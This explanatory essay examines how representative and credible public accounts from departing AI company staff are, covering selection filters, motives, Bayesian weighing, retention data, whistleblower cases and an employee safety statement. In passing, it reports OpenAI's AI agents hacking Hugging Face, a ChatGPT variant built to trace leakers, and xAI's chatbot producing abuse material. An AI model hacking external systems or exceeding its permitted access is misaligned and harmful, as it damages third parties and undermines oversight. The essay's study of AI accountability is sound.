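# How representative are departing AI staff? Selection, motives and limited views in insider accounts

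## Departing AI staff as a source of evidence

A departing insider is someone who has resigned or been dismissed from a company that builds advanced AI and who speaks publicly about the company, and an account is what that person says. Journalists and lawmakers treat these accounts as important testimony, but the accounts are hard to weigh because the speakers are not a random sample of staff, each worked in only one part of a large company, and they often have a stake in being believed.

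Outsiders still listen to departing staff because the evidence on whether developers keep their safety commitments is mostly internal. These commitments are published promises about testing, safeguards or limits on their models, which the larger developers often set out in a document called a safety framework. The internal evidence includes test results, meeting notes, computing budgets and emails before a launch. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, observed that most information about developers' practices comes from what they deliberately disclose. It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they make public. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about efforts to reduce them. The index itself relies on reports that the developers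 submitted.

Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a company may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. A regulator then has little reason to investigate. California has since passed SB 53, which requires transparency from developers of the most capable models and widens whistleblower protection for their staff. Even so, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public, regulators or even AI workers to learn whether companies apply their voluntary standards.

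Outsiders sometimes get to see a company's internal records too. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI later promised outside evaluators wider access. But the two groups needed OpenAI's permission, and they called their own investigation "brief".

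Outsiders have little ability to check whether an AI company has kept its promises. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, whose job was to stop AI from disempowering humanity or wiping it out. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1–2%, which nobody could have worked out from the company's website. A change to the promise itself is much easier to catch. When Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, dropped a core safety commitment in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* could cover the removal because the commitment had been public.

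Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021 (the first of them had left in late 2020), and it has since pitched itself as the more safety-minded developer, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In May 2024 Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of getting models to do what people intend), resigned and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. The next month current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, left OpenAI that October on outwardly friendly terms, hoping to publish more freely. In February 2026 safety researchers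 at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit within about a week of each other, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and on 3 October David Robinson published an essay about why he had just left the company's safety staff.

Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that before Coxon, most public criticism concerned OpenAI and Anthropic had largely escaped it. Anthropic may have behaved better, or its unhappy staff may have been fewer, newer or quieter. A count of public complaints cannot distinguish between these explanations.

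### The forms an account takes

The resignation post is the fastest form of insider account. The writer controls every word and nobody asks a follow-up question. Some posts begin in another form. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote a farewell letter to colleagues and later posted it on X, according to *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026). In it, Sharma described a world "in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI is only one. Strangers on X had to guess at the context for that line, which colleagues would have known.

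An essay gives more room for argument and usually passes through an editor. Robinson published one in The Atlantic and then gave a radio interview. Interviews are valuable because someone else picks the questions, and people tend to mention qualifications that they left out of a post.

Every signatory to a joint letter has to accept the text, so it tends towards what they all agree on, and it can be hard to tell who saw what. People who still worked at AI companies also signed the Right to Warn letter, most of them anonymously, so it only partly represents departing staff. In a reply to a dismissal, the speaker is answering a charge. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, is both a joint letter and a reply to a dismissal. The three researchers, whom OpenAI dismissed, defended their conduct and made recommendations to the company's safety committees. They also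 stated what each of them had worked on, which lets a reader judge which parts of the letter each could know at first hand.

### Whistleblowers and general warnings

Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing inside an organisation. A whistleblower in this sense reports something specific that someone with access to the records can check, such as a promised test that never took place. A departing employee might instead give a general warning, for instance that the industry is moving too fast or that the technology could kill a great many people. Such a warning may be true and important, but no single document will settle it.

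News reports often use "whistleblower" for both. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls Coxon an "Anthropic whistleblower" in its headline, although he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and was concerned about what racing would do to it later. The speaker of New York's City Council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, then asked Coxon to appear at a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Companies tend to make the opposite mistake, and Transformer notes that they sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee.

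The wrong label can mislead the audience and hurt the speaker. People who hear "whistleblower" expect evidence of wrongdoing, and if they find none, they may dismiss a warning that didn't depend on it. Existing whistleblower protections also tend to apply only if the subject of the disclosure qualifies, which in many sectors means a breach of the law, and if the employee uses established reporting channels. A post on X about human extinction would be unlikely to meet either condition.

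Many accounts fall between a general worry about the future and an allegation of a specific breach. Leike's "shiny products" complaint was about how OpenAI set its priorities at the time, but the phrase doesn't identify a particular breach. The claim about the superalignment team's computing power is among the most specific, because a published figure can be compared with an internal one.

### Five kinds of claim

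The credibility of an account has to be judged claim by claim, because one account can contain claims of at least five kinds: something the speaker witnessed, something the speaker heard, a judgement of colleagues' intentions, a forecast, and a moral verdict.

David Robinson's account of OpenAI combines observation, a judgement of intentions, a forecast and a verdict. He spent three and a half years there and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he is largely describing what he witnessed when he says that sprinting from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He judges his former colleagues' intentions favourably, writing that they "try to make good choices", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI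 Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his forecast that OpenAI's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which he expects to grow as the systems become more capable. His verdict, which he gave to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, is that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough" and that the culture at OpenAI "is broken". Jasmine Wang's account includes hearsay. Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that she had heard "vague rumors" about them were going round inside the company, which by then she could no longer observe for herself.

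The usual worries about departing staff apply more to some kinds of claims than to others. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people heard from differ systematically from the people one wants to know about. It does little to weaken a report of something the speaker witnessed. If a launch went ahead without a promised test, that is true however unusual the person reporting it. Selection is a bigger problem when generalizing from that launch to others. For a witnessed claim, the speaker's vantage point matters more, meaning what their role, rank, team and dates of employment allowed them to see. Motive matters too, less because people invent events than because they leave out those that don't fit their story.

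Hearsay depends on the word of a second person, whose motives and position the audience usually cannot examine. One rumour can also reach a dozen employees, who then appear to be independent sources.

A grievance probably distorts judgements of intention the most, since someone who has just lost a dispute has an obvious reason to think badly of the winners. Even a speaker without a grievance is guessing at other people's intentions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak to all of his colleagues' reasons for resigning, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to human-level AI and not ready for it. People who leave for a strong reason will tend to suspect that others left for the same one.

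Selection distorts departing staff's forecasts more than the other evidence they give. People who expect a catastrophe have more reason to quit and to say so publicly, so leavers' public forecasts could predict high risk even if every forecast were sincere and the remaining staff were calm. Inside access helps a little, because staff see models before the public does, but it doesn't show them what will happen in two years.

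Departing employees' moral judgments are the weakest evidence about the company. Two people can agree on every fact about a developer but disagree about whether it is irresponsible to keep building, and the one who thinks it is will be more likely to leave. Such a judgment does show that the person found things bad enough to act on, but readers who have the facts can judge for themselves.

### Vesting and the likelihood ratio

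The motives of departing staff depend partly on pay. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or options, which employees earn the right to keep by staying, a process called vesting. For example, a grant of 4,800 shares over four years might vest at 100 shares for each month worked, with nothing until the first anniversary. An engineer who left after eleven months would keep none, but would keep 1,300 by leaving after thirteen. Schedules vary. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic staff have to stay six months before their stock vests, and that he left after four.

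Employees who quit shortly before a vesting date give up money, which suggests that they mean what they say. Those who quit afterwards own part of the company they are criticising, so they may also lose money if people believe them. Even vested equity can be at risk, as Kokotajlo's case at OpenAI showed.

How much an account should change a reader's opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the account is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a developer has promised to run a certain test before every launch, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that it skipped the test last time. A former employee then says that the company did skip it. The reader estimates a 30% chance that this person would say so if it were true, and a 5% chance that they would say so if it were false, through misunderstanding or spite. The likelihood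 ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6. Multiplying the original odds by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, or a 60% chance that the company skipped the test.

If the employee had just lost a bitter dispute and had never worked near the testing team, the reader might think there was a 24% chance, instead of 5%, of hearing the same claim from them if it were false. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1.25, and the reader's estimate that the claim is true would rise only from 20% to about 24%.

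A second former employee's account, with the stronger ratio of six, would raise the reader's estimate from 60% to 90%, but only if that person knew about the test independently. If they heard about it from the first employee, their account adds almost nothing. An employee's silence is also evidence, though weak. On the first set of numbers, it should lower the estimate from 20% to about 16%.

A departing employee's general warning about AI says little about whether the company ran the tests it promised. The likelihood ratio is close to one, because a person who is frightened of the technology would probably give the same warning even if the company had run every test.

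Nobody can put exact figures on these chances for a real person, but a reader can find most of the things that would raise or lower them by asking four questions in order. Who is missing, among those who stayed and those who left quietly? What does the speaker want? What could they see from where they worked? Did they form the account as events happened, or after everyone knew how things had turned out?

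## Who leaves, who speaks and who stays silent

Before the public hears a former employee's account, a company must hire them, they must leave or be dismissed, they must decide to speak, and the press must decide to cover them. Some kinds of people are more likely than others to pass each of these four filters. The effects compound, so the people the public hears from can differ greatly from the staff as a whole, even if each filter is fairly weak.

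### Who joins

Some people join AI companies because they already fear AI and want to influence its development. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good it can and whose followers came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. If one of these early employees leaves and warns of catastrophe, they may only be repeating what they believed before they joined. A departure is more informative when the person has changed their mind. Someone who joined because they trusted a company to be careful, and left because they no longer did, probably learned something while they worked there, although they may have learned it from the news.

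Companies also select staff through interviews. Axios reported in August 2026 that every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which may be why other applicants remember milder versions. The question presumably favours people who put the mission ahead of money, or who have learned to say they do. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Two former employees told Axios that the question was added later, and an Axios source said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Staff who joined in 2021 may therefore differ considerably from those who joined in 2026, and an account from one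 group is a poor guide to what the other thinks.

Some of the most worried people also never join AI companies, because those who think nobody should be building advanced AI mostly don't apply for jobs building it. Even a very frightened departing insider was once willing to take the job, which makes it harder to attribute their criticism to hostility they held from the start.

### Who leaves

Some AI staff leave over disagreements, others leave for offers from rivals, and companies dismiss a few. Safety is only one source of disagreement. Nolan (2026) spoke to three current and two former staff of Google's main AI lab for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. They blamed the recent departures on cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. One former engineer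 complained that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products for Google.

Objections to DeepMind's tighter publication rules are harder to classify. The rules included a six-month embargo on some papers, and the Financial Times reported that they made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. A researcher could object because the public ought to know about those weaknesses, or because unpublished papers don't help their career.

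A leaver's destination is also an ambiguous sign of motive. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reported. Those who chose Anthropic may have done so because of their views on safety, or equally because of what they thought its shares would be worth after its stock market listing, which followed in November.

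Many people leave for several reasons at once. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leadership was not taking safety seriously enough, but some said personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also played a role. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a departure that involved no safety dispute. Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, said her role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused position. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how much her stated reasons and OpenAI's offer each contributed to her decision.

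When staff are dismissed, the company chooses who leaves. A company that dismisses persistent objectors will produce unusually critical former staff, while one that dismisses people for breaking rules may produce former staff with worse judgement than average. Dismissed staff do not choose when they leave, so the date of departure is no evidence of how strongly they felt. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, for example, might otherwise have stayed for years.

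### Who speaks, and whom the press covers

Staff who leave thinking that their company handles its models reasonably well have little reason to write an essay saying so. Reporters then choose which departures to cover. Coxon's resignation over safety made headlines around the world, as Nolan noted, and John Jumper's move from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026 was news because Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize. Reporters have little reason to cover a little-known engineer who leaves satisfied with the company's testing, even if a regulator would want to know that engineer's opinion.

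Reporters also depend on people who will talk to them. Nolan's account of how Anthropic has struggled to preserve its safety culture relies on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, which employs more than 5,000. Using so few sources is normal in journalism, and the five may well be right, but their accounts can't show how common their views are among staff.

### What the filters do to the numbers

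A hypothetical company has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom are alarmed about how it treats safety. In one year, 30% of the alarmed staff and 15% of the rest leave. Among those who leave, 10% of the alarmed and 1% of the others speak publicly.

| | Alarmed | Not alarmed | Alarmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Leavers | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| Public speakers | 6 | 1.2 | 83% |

The figures are averages, so they can include fractions of a person. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds that a random employee is alarmed are 1 to 4. Alarmed staff are twice as likely to leave as other staff, so the odds among leavers are 1 to 2. Alarmed leavers are ten times as likely to speak as other leavers, so the odds among those who speak are 5 to 1.

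Press coverage and hiring filter people in the same way. If the press covers half of the alarmed speakers but only a tenth of the others, the odds rise to 25 to 1, and 96% of the former employees in the news are alarmed. A newspaper reader would conclude that nearly everyone who had worked at the company was alarmed, when four-fifths of the staff were not. If alarmed people were also twice as likely to join the company as other qualified candidates, only 11% of the qualified candidates were alarmed.

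Now suppose the company starts threatening its critics, and the share of alarmed leavers who speak falls from 10% to 2%. The number of public critics drops from 6 to 1.2. The 200 alarmed people inside the company are as alarmed as before, but an outsider who counts critics would think the company had dealt with four-fifths of the problem.

A reader can't work out how many staff are alarmed from the number of public critics without knowing what share of alarmed employees leave and what share of those speak. On a staff of 1,000, six critics could come from 60 alarmed employees, if half left and a fifth of those spoke. They could also come from 200, if 30% left and 10% of those spoke, or from 600, if 10% left and 10% of those spoke. The alarmed share of the staff could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 60% in these examples.

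The number of critics also doesn't show whether the alarm is justified. Every figure in the table would be the same if all 200 alarmed employees had misunderstood the company's testing. An account from one critic who had the test records would be better evidence than accounts from all six without the records.

### How departures change those who remain

Departures also change the group left behind. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard framework for this in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or speak up and try to fix it (voice). Loyal members are more inclined to stay and speak up.

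Exit can weaken voice. In one of Hirschman's examples, a public school declines and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to say what has gone wrong. Hirschman writes that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave. An AI company could lose its internal critics in the same way. If a safety researcher whose objections used to delay launches resigns, the next launch may go more smoothly simply because nobody in the meeting knows what to object to.

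Exit can also prompt voice. In 1989 the flight of East Germans to the West helped bring people who wanted to stay into the streets to protest, and a well-publicised resignation might likewise encourage colleagues to complain. A resignation post combines exit and voice. Hirschman contrasted immigrants, who soon stop caring about the place they left, with émigrés, who try to change it from outside. Most people who change jobs in AI behave like immigrants, but the public hears almost entirely from the émigrés, the insiders who leave and speak out.

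*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes how selective departure changes a group's opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, borrowed the idea from physics. Researchers can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky argued that something similar happens when a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder. The doubters leave first, so the average member becomes more committed even though nobody has changed their mind. Those who remain then hear fewer objections and may push one another toward more extreme views.

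At an AI company, the worried staff would be the ones to leave, and the remaining workforce would be calmer. In the invented example, departures alone have a modest effect. After the first year, 140 of the remaining 820 staff are alarmed, so the alarmed share falls from 20% to 17%. If the same fractions of each group left every year and nobody joined, the share would take four years to fall to about 10%. Hiring can easily matter more. If the company grew to 2,000 people in that first year and one in ten recruits was alarmed, the share would fall to 13%, with hiring accounting for more of the drop than departures.

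The evidence for the rest of Yudkowsky's argument is thin, consisting of an analogy and some anecdotes, including a split among the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand and a quarrel on a mailing list. One commenter quoted a 2011 Slate article about later studies of failed prophecies, which found that most of the groups had made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. None had begun recruiting intensely, as the classic study of a flying-saucer cult had predicted. The surge of fanaticism that Yudkowsky wanted to explain may therefore be rarer than he assumed. The arithmetic still holds, and it means that a calm workforce is weak evidence against the people who left, since their departure helped make it calm.

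### Looking for a denominator

Readers can work out what share of departing staff are critics only if they know how many people left over the same period. AI developers rarely publish that number, but two firms have estimated how well the main developers retain staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measures retention, the share of recruits still at a company after a certain time. Zeki Data measures how many people each company hires for every one who leaves.

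| Developer | Retention, as TechRepublic gives it | Hires per departure, as Nolan gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The retention figures come from a talent report by SignalFire (2025), whose software tracks more than 650 million professionals. News reports differ on whom the figures cover. Fortune (2025) describes them as the retention rate for employees hired over the previous two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the 80% is the share of people hired by Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. TechRepublic's version is easier to interpret because everyone counted had the same two years in which to leave.

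It also makes the group small. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in one year, apparently 2023. The 80% would then describe roughly a hundred people, about 20 of whom left. That is very little evidence about a company that now employs more than 5,000 people, most of whom joined later and through a different hiring process.

Zeki's figures are more recent and cover 20,900 people at ten companies. They come from public information, which may miss some staff. They also leave out managers, executives and everyone in a non-technical role, so a manager who signed off a safety test would not appear in them. The ratio depends as much on hiring as on leaving, so a company could double it by hiring twice as many people, even if just as many left.

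Combined with a growth rate, though, the ratio of hires to departures gives a rough departure rate. If a company grows by a fraction g in a year and hires r people for each one who leaves, its departures are g/(r − 1) of the staff it started with. Nolan gives growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 as roughly 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. With r − 1 equal to 21 for Anthropic and 4.7 for OpenAI, the departure rates are about 7% and 21%. These estimates are crude because they combine a growth rate averaged over several years with a ratio from 2025 alone.

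If 7% of Anthropic's roughly 5,000 employees left over a year, that would be about 350 people, compared with two public critics, Sharma and Coxon. This at least shows that public critics can be a very small share of leavers, even at a company that few people leave. But most of the 350 would know nothing about how Anthropic tests its models. The comparison should count only leavers from teams that could have seen a broken safety commitment, and neither Zeki nor SignalFire provides that number. Their published figures also don't separate resignations from dismissals.

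Fast growth also makes a low departure rate less reassuring. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates from Anthropic's age and growth that its employees have a median tenure of about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is about right, half of the staff have had little time to become disillusioned, and few can compare what the company does now with what it promised three years ago.

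### Why people stay silent

Some people stay silent because they have agreed to. Employment contracts usually require confidentiality, and some AI staff have also signed non-disparagement terms, which forbid them to criticise the company. Others stay silent to protect the value of their shares.

Loyalty also keeps people quiet. Someone who leaves may have friends who still work at the company and are trying to make it safer. Hirschman argued that people who gave up a lot to join something are slower to admit doubts about it. He was writing about immigration to the United States, but the argument also fits someone who spent months preparing for interviews and turned down other offers to get in.

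Career concerns are another reason to stay silent. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took 60% of the technical staff who left DeepMind, so a researcher who criticises one developer may put off the few others that would pay as much. Even the applicant who told Axios about a question in Anthropic's culture interview asked for anonymity, for fear of hurting future job opportunities. The stakes can be higher for foreign staff, because a worker whose visa depends on an employer may have to find another sponsor quickly or leave the country, and the most likely sponsor is often another AI company.

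Some of the most worried employees may stay, and keep quiet in public, because they think they can do more good from inside. The more dangerous a researcher thinks the next launch is, the stronger this reason to stay becomes. Hirschman noticed an "extreme reluctance" among American public officials to resign in protest against policies they opposed. If AI researchers are similar, the people who resign will not always be those who saw the worst problems.

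Finally, many departing staff have nothing to report. They worked on billing software or chip design, or they saw the safety testing and thought it was fine. This is probably the most common reason for silence, and it is easy to forget because it doesn't make the news.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) cites three studies of other workplaces, from 1986, 2005 and 2013, which found that people who perceive a greater threat of retaliation are less inclined to report wrongdoing. These findings concern intentions, and people who say they would report misconduct may not do so.

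Anonymity is the usual remedy, but it fails when few people knew the secret. Richter and Kusner describe an employee who reports a problem confidentially to an auditor. The auditor soon investigates the company, and the company works out who must have talked. They modelled an auditor who receives reports about several companies and chooses which to audit next, while the companies see only those choices. They proved that if the auditor protects sources by sometimes ignoring the reports and picking a company at random, the audits are poorly targeted. With ten companies, an auditor who always picks at random misses the one with the most reports 90% of the time. An auditor who picks at random just often enough to guarantee that the audits raise a company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed a particular report by at most five percentage points still misses it 80% of the time.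 Adding random noise to a running count of reports worked much better in simulations, but nobody has yet shown that it would reassure a frightened employee.

Employees at OpenAI have a more immediate reason to worry about being identified. According to a February 2026 disclosure listed by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, the company's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with these records and identify which employees had access to the leaked information. Such a tool could deter staff from talking to the press even if it never identified a leaker.

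### When silence is evidence

Silence from many employees can be strong evidence against a claim, even though one employee's silence is weak evidence. Suppose 20 people would have known if a company had skipped a promised test, and each independently had a 10% chance of saying so. The chance that all 20 would stay quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A reader who initially put the probability of a skipped test at 20% should lower it to about 3% after hearing nothing, assuming nobody would have invented the story.

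If each person had only a 1% chance of speaking, all 20 would stay silent 82% of the time, and the reader's estimate should fall only to 17%. This calculation assumes that the 20 people decide independently. If they have signed the same contract and fear the same manager, they are likely to stay silent together, and their silence is then only slightly stronger evidence than one person's.

Staff silence is the strongest evidence that there was nothing to leak if many people would have known, if they had a fairly safe way to tell someone, and if staff at the same company have revealed similar things before. It is very weak evidence about a decision that two executives took in private. It can also become weaker over time, because once employees learn that their employer is tracing leaks, another month of silence no longer suggests that there was nothing to leak.

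### A collection of people who spoke

In April 2026 AIWI released one of the few reviews of whistleblowing cases related to AI safety. It covered more than 70 cases, of which AIWI published 22. The whistleblower is named in six of these. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures to journalists, and the examples in AIWI's announcement date from March 2025 to February 2026.

The named cases include Daniel Kokotajlo, grouped with the other signatories of the Right to Warn letter, and Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after executives blocked publication of AI ethics research. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. The other three cases have less to do with whether AI developers keep their safety commitments. Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook documents about the harm its products caused, Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored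 search engine for China, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla.

AIWI found that all six had tried internal channels first, and that some form of change at the company followed in every case. The selection limits what this can show, because AIWI drew on public sources. A complaint that changes something produces hearings, new policies and news stories, but one that a company ignores may leave no public trace, and so would be unlikely to get into the 70, let alone the 22.

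The cases that AIWI reviewed but didn't publish, of which there are at least 48, could alone change the result. AIWI's announcement doesn't include how many involved a named person or what came of them. If 20 involved a named person and none of those led to any change, the success rate would fall from six out of six to six out of 26, or 23%. Employees deciding whether to speak, AIWI's intended readers, need a rate that includes such cases. AIWI does caution that its findings apply only to the named cases and rest on publicly available information.

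What counts as "change" also varies widely. Google abandoned the search engine, a decision AIWI says Poulson helped bring about, while Microsoft kept its image generator on the market and updated some safety features. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate any of this, so it cannot rule out that some of the changes would have happened anyway. Three of the six whistleblowers went on to found organisations that work on AI accountability. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but has not found another job.

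OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for five. Those two companies may have behaved worse than the others, their staff may have been more willing to talk, or reporters may have had better contacts there. AIWI concluded that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure, which suggests that a tally of named critics misses most of the people who speak. But the anonymous sources can't all be added to a count of departing insiders, because some of them had not left. The case about xAI's chatbot producing child abuse material, for example, came from more than 30 current and former workers.

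## Comparing leavers with the staff who stay

One way to test whether leavers are unusual is to find out whether current staff at the same companies say the same things. If most current staff described their company as leavers do, it would matter little that the public hears from such a filtered group of leavers. But current staff have more to lose by talking, and outsiders have no staff list to sample from. Most of what the public knows about current staff's views comes from petitions and anonymous remarks.

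### A statement signed by more than a thousand stayers

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. It warns that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. Its one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that progress. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Its website later listed 1,171, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August.

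The signatories include Dario Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They also include a recruiter and an account executive, who would have had little reason to see a safety test. Signing was not an act of dissent, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied most of the names. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

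In the statement, the employees don't accuse any company of skipping a test or breaking a promise, or ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The headline of a CNN story on the website of ABC7, a local television station, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), went further than the statement.

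The signatories' views differ widely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, signed despite opposing a stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the drafters won such wide support partly by asking for preparation rather than action, and by not spelling out how bad the worst outcomes could be. He thought this was the right choice, but it means that a signature shows only the minimum that a person believes.

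Mowshowitz also published Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who had signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the signatories listed Google as their employer and at least one worked in its cloud business. Later signatures would raise all three shares, but not by much. Even if everyone else who had signed by 2 August worked at Anthropic, its share would be below 14%.

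The share of Anthropic's staff who supported the statement could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%, because the 90% who did not sign may not have disagreed with it. Some may not have seen it in time, and others may avoid petitions or may have thought this one too weak. Mowshowitz noted that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on senior staff. Signatories select themselves just as public critics do, although they give up much less by signing than they would by resigning.

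An earlier petition shows how much these counts depend on what people are asked to sign. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists signatures from six current staff at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, but none from the companies' leaders. Nine months later Anthropic had about 90 times as many signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*. Its workforce had grown, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, but those changes probably explain only part of the increase. The later statement also asked for less, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it.

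Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous on the first day, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Some may have been worried about online abuse or a future employer. But if nearly a quarter of signatories withheld their names from a statement their bosses supported, a statement accusing those bosses would presumably attract far fewer names.

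The same list includes Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI. Both still worked at those companies in July, but by early October Coxon had resigned and OpenAI had dismissed Wang. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, signed as a current employee of Anthropic. Coxon and Amodei signed the same warning less than two months before Coxon quit Amodei's company. They disagreed about what a company should do about the danger, and a survey that asked only whether AI is dangerous would have missed that disagreement.

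### What agreement about risk can confirm

Hundreds of current staff with a large financial stake in their companies' success have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes a real risk of losing control. This is good evidence against dismissing leavers on the grounds that only embittered former staff are frightened of what their employers are building. The statement also supports a point many leavers make about incentives, since it describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

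A general warning, whether it comes from one leaver or carries 500 signatures, does almost nothing to confirm a claim that a company broke a safety commitment. The warning would be about as likely whether or not the company had run its promised tests. Competitive pressure gives a company a motive to skip a test, but its rivals have the same motive, and some of them may have run every test they promised.

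Another reason not to count the signatures as hundreds of separate confirmations is that people who work together read the same memos and listen to the same executives. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a November 2026 Washington Post report that Amodei leads Anthropic's staff through essays, long Slack messages and twice-monthly company-wide talks, and that these have established a shared set of beliefs. If Amodei is wrong about something, many employees may be wrong in the same way.

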